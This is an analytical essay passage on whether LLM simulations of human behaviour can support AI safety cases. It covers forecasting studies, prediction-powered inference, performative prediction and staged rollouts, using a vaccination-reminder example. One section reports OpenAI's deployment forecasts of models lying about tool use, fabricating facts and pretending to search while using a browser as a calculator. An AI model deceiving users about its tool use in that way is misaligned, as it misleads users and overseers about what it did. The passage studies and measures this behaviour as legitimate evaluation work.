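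Some evidence suggests that learned models pick up patterns that carry over to new situations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, without writing down a theory of why people answered as they did. In studies excluded from the training data, this training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the spread of human answers.

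But the argument only shows that an implicit model *could* include the scam reaction. The output of +0.4 doesn't show whether it did, or how much weight it gave the reaction. People may also write about being scammed far more often than about glancing at a message and booking an appointment, in which case the model could exaggerate the problem. The only way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with what people do.

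### The experiments that supporters cite

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the best-known comparison. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, all preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans before collecting data. They gave GPT-4 the materials from each experiment and had it answer as a range of Americans would. The predicted treatment effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as people's forecasts.

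*Nature* published the final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 might have been recalling results from its training data rather than predicting them. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, identifies the key question as whether they can simulate behaviour in entirely new experiments. In the *Nature* study, correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memory can't explain the whole result.

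GPT-4 did exaggerate the effects, by about a factor of two according to the German newspaper taz (*Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*), which adds that human forecasters exaggerate too. Correlation doesn't detect this, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. If GPT-4 exaggerated everything equally, a developer could halve its predictions, and +0.4 would become +0.2. But the +0.4 might combine a gain of 0.9 from persuasion with a loss of 0.5 from backlash. If the model doubled only the gain, the true effect would be 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 points, so the reminders would do no good, although they would still meet the safety claim.

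A correlation of 0.85 also leaves room for large errors in single cases. Suppose the true effects in a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 5 points. Even after a perfect correction for exaggeration, the typical error is

5 × √(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 2.6 points.

The prediction for the reminders is only 1.4 points above the level at which the claim fails. Effects of reminders may vary by much less than 5 points, which would make the errors smaller. That would probably also lower the correlation, since nearly equal effects are harder to rank. The *Nature* study gives some support for this concern, because correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A test of several reminder messages would be more like a megastudy than like most of the 70 survey experiments.

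A model with a good average record can also be weak in particular areas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments. It was right about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and on studies outside Western countries. A health service whose patients include many recent immigrants would need to see the model's record for people like them.

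Cui, Li and Zhou ran a larger comparison, using language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reports that they replicated 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Interactions matter for the reminders because a message that persuades most people may repel those who already distrust the health service. The same paper reports that when Leng repeated classic experiments in behavioural economics, the wording of a choice had only a weak effect on language models' responses. A developer using a model to compare two wordings of a reminder could therefore find no difference even though patients would respond differently to them.

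The models in the Cui study also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, according to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. If 100 of 200 possible effects were real, a model with the highest rate on both counts would produce significant results for 81 of the real effects and 83 of the others, so a significant result from it would be worthless as evidence that an effect exists. This is a pessimistic reading, because the two rates may belong to different models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. A researcher can also simulate so many participants that tiny differences become significant.

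For a safety case, the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the simulation invents a backlash, the developer takes an unnecessary precaution, but if it misses one, people go unvaccinated. Even at the best replication rate for main effects, the model failed to reproduce 19% of them, and a reviewer would want to know how many of those effects were harms.

Hullman and colleagues object to trusting a model in new studies because it matched people in earlier ones, since that agreement cannot rule out a systematic bias in the next study. They consider such simulations useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming a result, unless researchers correct them with new human data. A reliabilist can reply that no evidence about people comes with a guarantee, and that a safety case needs to show only that the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable, but the developer must then estimate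 the risk of error for the specific forecast in the safety case, and neither a correlation nor a replication rate provides that estimate.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the *Nature* study but warned that predicting human responses is not the same as understanding them. People who would accept an opaque model on its record can agree with him, because their argument does not depend on understanding.

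### Newer models and simple guesses

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so these results describe models that developers have since replaced. An old model's record does not carry over to a new one, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In September, Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, published a test of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each of several thousand Americans who had answered one of three surveys earlier in the year, then had the twins answer the same questions (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A model can misjudge what people think and still correctly predict how a message would change it.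 But the twins also missed a real change. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) shows approval of President Trump falling from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins put it at 46% both times.

A study in *Scientific Reports* the same month tested 27 models on the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to simulated social media posts. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that the models were right 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, of only whether a person would like or dislike a post, the best models did better than chance, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no predictive ability and 1 means perfect prediction. Newer models did not always do better. Grok 3 Mini Fast, a small model from xAI,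 came first in the initial test, ahead of GPT-5.2.

An accuracy of 70.7% would look respectable in a safety case that left out the simple baseline's 79.3%. A safety case therefore needs to report a simple baseline alongside the model's record. For the reminders, an obvious baseline is the measured effect of last year's campaign.

### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) is the most careful recent example of building a record, though for a different kind of forecast. It describes a method that OpenAI uses to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Language-model graders then count how many of the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After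 release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the predicted rates with the observed ones.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The team preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that the simulation would forecast the model's rates in these categories better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The second was that it would beat estimates from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

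The team filed its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in their baseline figures, both of which had made their method look better. A reviewer can find all this in the paper's appendix, along with how each version changed the results.

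The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a category of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The existing tests got 7 right. The 13 cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect. Only four cases were blind forecasts, all for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen.

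The exact rates were less impressive. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts looked like this, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

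The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The first hypothesis therefore got no support (p ≈ 0.66). The second had some support after the corrections (p ≈ 0.047), although the researchers say this no longer counts as a confirmatory result. The audit of real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted.

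Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. They could trace the errors only because they had recorded a numerical prediction and then checked it. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the releases was 1.5-fold, but the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

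Outsiders can repeat part of the exercise. When the researchers ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative. An auditor could use such data to check a developer's forecasts without access to private conversations.

Deployment Simulation forecasts what the AI system will do but not how society will respond. It holds the user's earlier messages fixed and generates only one reply. If a new model were so agreeable that people began asking it for different things, the simulation would not include those later requests. For the vaccination reminders, the method could estimate how often the system will write something medically false or needlessly alarming, but not how many readers will then go to the clinic.

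### What a record of public reactions would need

A similar record for social responses would need many similar deployments. Suppose a simulation forecasts that each campaign will stay within its permitted loss, and every campaign does. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95^n^, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. The developer therefore needs 59 straight successes to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1% or more. A health service that ran one campaign a year would need 59 years to reach 59. Twenty services running three campaigns a year each could do it within a year.

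Those campaigns would also have to be reasonably independent. If one hostile news story can affect all of them, 59 successes in a quiet winter are much weaker evidence than the calculation implies. OpenAI's record has a similar problem, because its 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes come from only three releases, and one fault in the simulation can make the forecasts wrong in several categories at once.

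The outcomes have to be measurable. OpenAI can count bad replies directly, but measuring a treatment effect requires a comparison group that does not get the message. If about 70% of people normally get vaccinated, measuring the effect to within half a percentage point takes roughly 65,000 people in each group. That is possible in a campaign for a million people but not in one for 20,000.

Results must also arrive while the model is still in use. OpenAI measured its outcomes between 7 and 21 days after release. Vaccination records might take a couple of months. A gradual loss of trust in health messages could take years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times. The developer could instead test the new model on past campaigns, but would have to show that the campaigns' results were not in its training data.

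The record will contain only deployments that went ahead, because a forecast of serious harm should stop a release. It still covers the cases the reviewer needs, those in which the simulation predicted that a system would be safe, and shows how often that prediction was right. It won't show how many useful systems the developer abandoned because of false alarms.

Routine reminders could meet these conditions if enough health services kept comparison groups and published their forecasts in advance. A company that releases a new kind of assistant to hundreds of millions of people has only one launch and no comparable group unaffected by it, so it would have almost no record to present.

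## The case for placing learned predictions inside an explicit argument

A developer without a long record could still use a learned model if the safety case did not depend on the model being right. The developer would give the model a limited job inside an argument whose other steps a reviewer can read. The model might predict the effect of the vaccination reminders, and the developer would correct the prediction using data on real patients. It might draft the reminder formula for specialists to check. Or it might only interpret patients' replies, while written rules determine what to send next.

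### Why resemblance is not enough

The correction is necessary because a simulation can resemble people closely and still get an effect wrong. Hullman and colleagues explain why, using an econometric analysis by Ludwig and others. Even if a simulation has matched human answers in many earlier studies, two more conditions must hold before its answers can replace people's in a new study. First, the model's training data must not include the earlier studies but omit the new one, because its earlier accuracy would then overstate how well it will do. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the analysis compares. For the reminders, the average error would have to be the same with and without the message, and it would not be if the simulation failed to reproduce a backlash.

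Even very accurate predictions can fail the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment by Egami and others in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression that used those labels could still be off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A similarity score measures how large the errors are, but the bias depends on which cases they affect. Researchers need human answers from a new study to find out which cases those are.

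### Correcting the simulation with a pilot

Statistical calibration collects some of those answers and uses them to correct the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method a general form, building on estimators that survey statisticians already used. Let *Y* be 1 if a person gets vaccinated and 0 if not, let *X* be what the developer knows about that person, and let *f(X)* be the model's prediction. Then average uptake is

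E[Y] = E[f(X)] + E[Y − f(X)].

This is true however bad the model is, because the two *f* terms cancel. The developer can estimate the first term cheaply by running the model on a large number *N* of people. The second term is the model's average error, and estimating it requires real outcomes, but only for a smaller number *n*. Replacing both terms with sample averages gives the basic estimator:

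estimate = (mean prediction in the large sample) + (mean of *Y* − *f(X)* in the small sample).

Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

√(variance of *f* / *N* + variance of (*Y* − *f*) / *n*),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. When *N* is very large, the first part nearly vanishes, so the precision depends on the small sample and on how well the model predicts individuals. For a treatment effect, the developer does the calculation once for people who get the message and once for people who don't, then subtracts.

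The basic method assumes that the people in both samples come from the same population. If the pilot includes only volunteers, the model's average error for them may not apply to everyone else, although weighting can correct for known differences such as age. The model must also be independent of the pilot data. A developer who tried 20 prompts and kept the one that best matched the pilot would make the error look smaller than it is. The developer could instead choose the prompt using half the pilot and measure the error in the other half.

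Suppose the health service runs a pilot in which 20,000 people get the reminders and 20,000 don't, and about half of each group gets vaccinated. If the simulation is no use for telling which individuals will go, the standard error of the correction is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20,000) = 0.005,

or 0.5 percentage points. The simulation predicted an effect of +0.4 points, and the pilot puts the correction at −0.9. The corrected effect is therefore −0.5, with a 95% interval of −0.5 ± 0.98, or about −1.5 to +0.5. Since the interval includes losses above the permitted 1 point, the developer has not established the claim, though the pilot hasn't shown that it is false either.

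The simulation contributed very little to this result. We can rearrange the estimator as

(mean outcome in the pilot) + (mean prediction in the large sample − mean prediction in the pilot).

If the service chose the pilot patients at random, the last bracket is close to zero, and the estimate is roughly what the pilot measured without the model, about −0.5. The model helps only by correcting for chance differences, for example if the group that got messages happened to include too many older people, who get vaccinated more often.

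The gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and others that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another study applied the method to two large surveys and found gains of up to 14%. In the reminder example, 13% more data would narrow the interval only to about −1.4 to +0.4. Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85, but that figure measured how well GPT-4 predicted average effects across experiments, whereas calibration needs predictions about individuals. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting, a correlation of *r* between individual predictions and outcomes multiplies the effective sample size by 1/(1 − *r*²), so a gain of 14% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35.

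An estimate of −0.5 would establish the claim if the pilot had about 77,000 people in each group, or 68,000 with a 13% gain from the simulation. Needing 9,000 fewer patients per group may justify the extra work in a large health study. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure the bias would be just as happy using that data alone, and for many safety cases they will be.

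Calibration shows a reviewer how the developer chose the patients, how large the correction was and how uncertain it is, but not why the simulation was wrong by 0.9 points. The correction would be the same whether the model exaggerated persuasion or missed a backlash. A variant that Ludwig and others proposed shows a little more, because it uses the human data to fit a second model that predicts the first model's error from people's characteristics. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the simulation is accurate for pensioners but greatly overestimates the effect on people under 30, and ask whether the service plans to send the new messages mainly to young people.

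### What a pilot cannot measure

A pilot cannot reveal a backlash that begins only when everyone gets the messages. The simplest formula is effect = *a* − *q* × *d*. Suppose persuasion adds 0.5 points (*a*) and learning that a machine wrote the message reduces uptake by 5 points (*d*). If no newspaper covers the pilot, perhaps 4% of recipients find out (*q*), and the effect is 0.5 − 0.04 × 5 = +0.3 points. If the pilot were large enough to measure this to within 0.3 points, the interval would run from 0 to +0.6, and the developer could report that the claim holds comfortably.

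Then the service sends the messages to a million people, a national newspaper runs the story, and 40% find out. The effect is now 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 points, far outside the interval. The statistics were correct for the conditions of the pilot, which no longer apply. Weighting the pilot's patients by age or income would not help, because none of them had read the story.

Publicity could also affect the comparison group. If a local story appeared during the pilot, people who never got a message might read it and start to distrust the health service. Uptake would then fall in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the damage. The service could reduce this problem by sending the messages to whole towns and comparing those with other towns, but national news reaches every town. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument about publicity, because the calibrated estimate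 covers only how patients respond without it.

Some researchers instead calibrate simulations against past behaviour, which is cheaper than running a pilot. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) asked ten simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates how they would behave under pandemic restrictions. They then fitted a straight line for each of six kinds of activity to convert the answers into changes in Google's mobility data. In a test covering only ten dates, this method had a lower average error than a standard machine-learning forecast, but it did worse in three of the six categories, including time spent at home. A reviewer can read the slope of every line, but the slopes summarise how people behaved under past policies, so Lucas's objection to fitted coefficients may apply to them. Koaik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the causal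 effects in their what-if scenarios from observational data alone.

### A language model as the author of a causal model

A developer can also ask a language model to write the formula itself. For the reminders, it might add the scam reaction that the earlier formula left out:

effect = r × g − q × d − s × h,

where *s* is the share of recipients who suspect a scam and *h* is the fall in uptake among them. The first two terms came to +0.3 points at the central values used earlier. If *s* is 5% and *h* is 4 points, the new term subtracts 0.2, leaving +0.1. Because the scam reaction now has its own term, the service can check *s* by counting how many recipients report the message or phone to ask whether it is genuine.

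In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that automates much of this work. The user types in a situation, such as two people bargaining over a mug. GPT-4 proposes an outcome (whether they agree on a price), some possible causes, and a way to measure each. These choices form a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables affect which others. The system then creates simulated people who differ in the proposed causes, lets them bargain, asks them what happened, and fits the equations to their answers. Across 405 simulated negotiations, each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar in the seller's minimum price lowered it by an estimated 3.5.

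Researchers can change any of the system's choices and export the whole run, including the transcripts and stated reasons, so that others can repeat it. But no humans took part in these experiments, so the fitted equations describe how GPT-4's simulated people behave. A safety case would need separate evidence that patients behave the same way.

A developer who asks a language model for the value of *d* may get a very different answer from one who has the same model play several thousand patients. When Manning and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess 12 effects without running the simulations, it got the direction right in ten cases, but its guesses were on average 13 times as large as the simulated effects.

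In another experiment, three simulated bidders with different budgets competed for a piece of art. According to auction theory, the price should equal the second-highest budget. The table shows how far four methods' predictions were from the simulated prices.

| Method of predicting the price | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 guessing directly | 8,628 |
| GPT-4 guessing with the fitted equation | 1,505 |
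| The fitted equation alone | 725 |
| Auction theory | 128 |

The equation made GPT-4's guesses much more accurate, but it was more accurate still on its own. This is a reason to calculate the result of an audited formula directly instead of asking a language model to take the formula into account.

### Simulated experts

Murray and colleagues tried simulated experts because human ones were scarce. They used a language model to write profiles of imaginary cybersecurity specialists, such as a consultant who attacks companies' systems to test them. A model then answered as each of five specialists, giving a probability and a rationale, and the researchers averaged the five probabilities.

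Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared such estimates with those of human experts for a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a larger gap for a panel that used Claude Opus 4.1. The panel ranked tasks in the same order as the human experts, but its risk estimates were systematically higher, with an average difference of 12.8 percentage points from one of the human panels. Murray and colleagues concede that agreement would not prove that either panel was right.

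The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human ones did. This could make a risk model look more certain than it should, because one model played all five profiles and their opinions are therefore not independent. If each estimate is typically wrong by 2 points and the errors are independent, the average of five estimates is typically wrong by about 0.9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 1.8 points, so the four extra experts add almost no accuracy. Jackson and colleagues recommend putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones, which makes their answers easier to compare but cannot make them independent.

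The written estimates did expose another fault. Human and simulated experts estimated how much an AI system would help attackers if it could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The human estimates of total risk rose steadily as the tasks got harder, but the simulated experts sometimes estimated that a more capable system would help less, so the total risk did not always rise. A reviewer can see this on a graph, find the estimates responsible and ask for new ones.

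### Finding the errors in a draft

One objection is that a draft written by an opaque model may contain that model's errors, and making them readable does not reduce them. The usual reply is that reviewers can at least locate errors in a draft, though how well they can do this depends on the kind of error.

Wrong values are the easiest errors to catch. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, rewrote the rationales to match, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three altered values. This is encouraging, but the test had one reviewer and three errors. A reviewer who catches only 37% of false values would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The experiment also didn't test for errors that experts share with the language model.

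Wrong causal links take more skill to find. Manning and colleagues used their bargaining data to study what made conversations longer. In their experiment, the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both had an effect. When they fitted a plausible alternative equation that also treated reaching a deal as a cause of the conversation's length, both effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Reaching a deal was a "bad control", a variable that distorts an estimate because the causes under study affect it. A drafted model of the reminders could contain the same mistake if it compared only patients who had booked an appointment. If the message works by getting people to book, this comparison would hide most of its effect. A statistician could point to the faulty variable, but a doctor reviewing the model might think it sensible.

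Omissions are the hardest errors to find because reviewers have no written claim to question. The fitted auction equation had a term for each bidder's budget but none for the second-highest budget. Manning and colleagues knew from auction theory to add that term, and the equation then accounted for about 98% of the variation in price. No comparable theory covers everything that a million patients might do after getting a message.

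Testing the draft on simulated patients may not reveal what is missing. In this system, GPT-4 both proposed the causes and simulated the patients, so a reaction it tends to omit could be missing from both the draft and the test. The system can use a different language model for each, but models trained on similar text may omit the same reactions. It would be better to have specialists list possible reactions themselves before seeing the draft.

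The rationales need checking too. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' explanations left out information that had affected their answers. If a model estimates *d* at 6 points and cites distrust of automated letters, the reviewer can assess that reason as an argument for the number, but it may not be how the model arrived at 6.

The reply is therefore convincing for values, partly convincing for causal links, and weak for omissions. A drafted model is most useful to a developer when there is outside evidence to compare it with.

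### Leaving the decision to written rules

The learned model can have a smaller role still, describing the current situation while fixed rules decide what to do about it. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, tried this in a simulated care home with 30 residents over 200 days. The residents followed written equations. Every seven days, llama3:8b, a small language model from Meta, assessed the loneliest residents and scored how urgently each needed home visits or social events, from 0 to 1. The program averaged these scores and applied rules such as this one:

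*If the average priority for visits is above 0.75, raise the chance of a visit by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.5.*

A similar rule lowered the level of loneliness at which residents qualified for visits. Another rule made social events more intense, but only if more than 40% of residents were at high risk and the average priority for events was above 0.75. For comparison, the researchers let the language model set the policy itself within the same limits. The table shows average loneliness at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

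| Policy | Final loneliness |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Language model sets the policy | 0.687 |
| Language model diagnoses, with one simple switch for social events | 0.680 |
| Fixed policy | 0.674 |
| Language model diagnoses, written rules adjust the policy | 0.607 |

Loneliness was about 12% lower under the written rules than when the language model set the policy. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the rules' small, consistent steps, since the language model's own settings swung back and forth. But the rules also provided far more home visits. In every run they raised the chance of a visit from 0.3 to the maximum and made many more residents eligible. The researchers did not match the policies for cost or test a fixed policy that offered the maximum number of visits from the first day, which might have done just as well without any diagnosis. With only four runs of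 each policy and no real residents, the experiment shows that the design can work in a program but provides little evidence about whether it would help people.

The design makes the policy auditable. Anyone can read the rule, work out that raising the chance of a visit from 0.3 to 0.5 takes at least four weekly updates, and confirm that the chance can never exceed 0.5. These limits hold whatever the language model outputs, so a safety case could rely on them when the danger is doing too much too quickly.

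The language model still has a large influence through its scores. Zhong and colleagues varied their settings on two of the runs. Changing the 40% cut-off made no difference because the rule that uses it never took effect. Raising the cut-off for priority scores from 0.75 to 0.85 increased final loneliness from 0.636 to 0.680. Replacing the language model with one that scores everyone 0.1 lower would have the same effect, even though every written rule would stay the same. An auditor can read the cut-off but can't see why the model gave a resident 0.8 rather than 0.7.

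The health service could run its weekly survey of recipients in the same way. A language model would sort the answers, and a written rule would require the service to return to nurses' letters once 10% of recipients knew about the machine, below the 15% limit calculated earlier. But if the language model recognised only 60% of the answers that show a person knows, it would report 10% when the true share was almost 17%, and the service would act too late. Staff could find this error by reading a few hundred answers themselves, then lower the trigger to 6%. They would have to repeat the check whenever the service changed the language model or the wording of the question. They should also read the answers the model didn't count, because a rule based only on mentions of a machine would miss patients who think the message is a scam.

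## The case for not resting safety on social forecasts

A weekly survey with a fixed trigger works without any prediction of how many recipients will find out that a machine wrote their reminders. Someone who distrusts social forecasts would build the whole safety case this way. If nobody has sent machine-written reminders to a million people, neither an explicit model nor an LLM simulation has direct evidence behind it. On this view, the developer should start small, measure what people do, and withdraw the system if the results cross a limit fixed in advance. Forecasts can still help plan the release, but the safety claim should not depend on them.

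### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a good forecast of public behaviour can become wrong once people hear about it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers crowd onto a road that they expect to be quiet. A published safety case can also affect the behaviour it predicts. If a journalist reads that the developer expects 10% of recipients to find out about the machine, they may write an article that informs the rest.

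Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a single case and ℓ measures the error on it. Since θ appears in both places, there are two ways to make the error small, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in a later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023). The developer can predict people better, or use the model in a way that makes people easier to predict. A reminder system that stopped writing to patients it expected to miss their appointments might be very accurate, partly because those patients never got a reminder.

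In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. If R(ŷ) is the outcome after someone publishes the forecast ŷ, the forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. If the outcome lies between 0 and 100% and R is continuous, such a forecast always exists.

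Suppose the health service publishes its expected uptake, and people who see a high figure feel protected by everyone else and stay at home. If the percentage uptake is 90 − 0.2 × ŷ, where ŷ is the published forecast, a forecast of 80% leads to 74%, but a forecast of 75% comes true. Such a forecast may not exist if people's reactions jump. Suppose any forecast below 75% prompts volunteers to start a campaign that raises uptake to 80%, while any forecast of 75% or more makes them relax, and uptake falls to 70%. Then no published forecast can come true.

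Developers retrain their models on new data and use them again. In the first example, this would produce forecasts of 80%, 74%, 75.2% and so on, settling at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under certain mathematical conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in people's behaviour. If each extra point in the forecast reduced uptake by 1.5 points instead of 0.2, the forecasts would go from 80% to 67.5% to 86.25%, moving further from 75% each time.

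Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when the model's influence is strong, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In his simplest case, two rounds are enough to calculate the stable forecast. The second change above is −1.5 times the first, and the 75% figure follows from that ratio. But the calculation can fail if people's reactions change between rounds.

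So Morgenstern was too pessimistic about forecasting, but this only helps a safety case to a limited extent. Each round of retraining uses a release to real people, who bear the consequences of the early mistakes. A stable forecast can also correctly predict a bad outcome, such as the reminders cutting uptake by 5 points.

### Guards instead of accurate models

Engineers who build systems such as aircraft controls make a related argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a "dependability perspective", which requires developers and assessors to understand a system's workings and hazards almost completely. Machine learning doesn't allow this, because nobody can analyse the trained network in enough detail and tests cover only a small part of what it will encounter. From this perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model that a learned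 system has built. Bloomfield and Rushby also see merit in a "trustworthiness perspective", which allows some assurance from testing and analysing learned components, but they favour positions closer to the dependability perspective.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, simple components that can override the learned system. For example, a car's automatic emergency brake can use radar and the known dynamics of the vehicle to prevent forward collisions on highways, without identifying the object ahead. But it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision, so they add a second learned system. If the main system misclassifies an obstacle as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the second system might detect a possible hazard and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. The second system doesn't have to meet the same standard of assurance, since it only has to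 make emergencies rarer.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote about cars and language models, not forecasts of public reactions. If their approach were applied to the reminders, the LLM simulation would be the unreliable main model, the weekly survey would be the middle layer, and a cap on recipients with a stopping rule would be the guard. The comparison is imperfect because vaccination records take weeks to arrive, while radar measures distance almost immediately. Braking is also well understood, but stopping the messages does not make people forget the ones they have received.

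### Releasing the reminders in stages

Software companies already release many products in stages. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from Uber in which a new feature might go to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users. At each stage before the last, Uber compares the users who have the feature with an equally large random group who don't, and withdraws it if important measurements get worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar process for AI agents, with automatic criteria for withdrawal. One reason for releasing in stages is that tests before release miss so much. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study by Shankar and others whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".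 OpenAI's researchers likewise found the largest errors in Deployment Simulation only after release.

For the reminders, suppose that 70% of people normally get vaccinated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1 point, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the service needs about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.01² ≈ 26,000

people in each group. A 1% release reaches only 10,000, so it can't reliably detect such a fall, but it can detect a much larger one. A 10% release can do both.

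Under Uber's method, a rollout continues unless the data show a problem. A safety case has to require evidence of safety before the rollout continues, because a reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe. At the 10% stage, the service could expand to everyone only if the lower 95% confidence limit for the effect is above −1 point, which requires a measured effect above about −0.66. Applied at the 1% stage, the same rule would reject a completely harmless system more than half the time, so that stage needs a looser rule, such as stopping only if uptake is significantly lower among recipients.

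| | 1% stage | 10% stage | Everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get messages | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Typical chance error in the measured effect | 0.65 points | 0.2 points | No comparison group |
| Chance of stopping if uptake falls by 1 point | 46% | 95% | None |
| Vaccinations lost if uptake falls by 1 point | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Vaccinations lost if uptake falls by 3.5 points | 350 | 3,500 | 35,000 |

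The worst case in the explicit calculation was a fall of 3.5 points. The first stage would almost certainly detect a fall that large, after about 350 lost vaccinations instead of 35,000.

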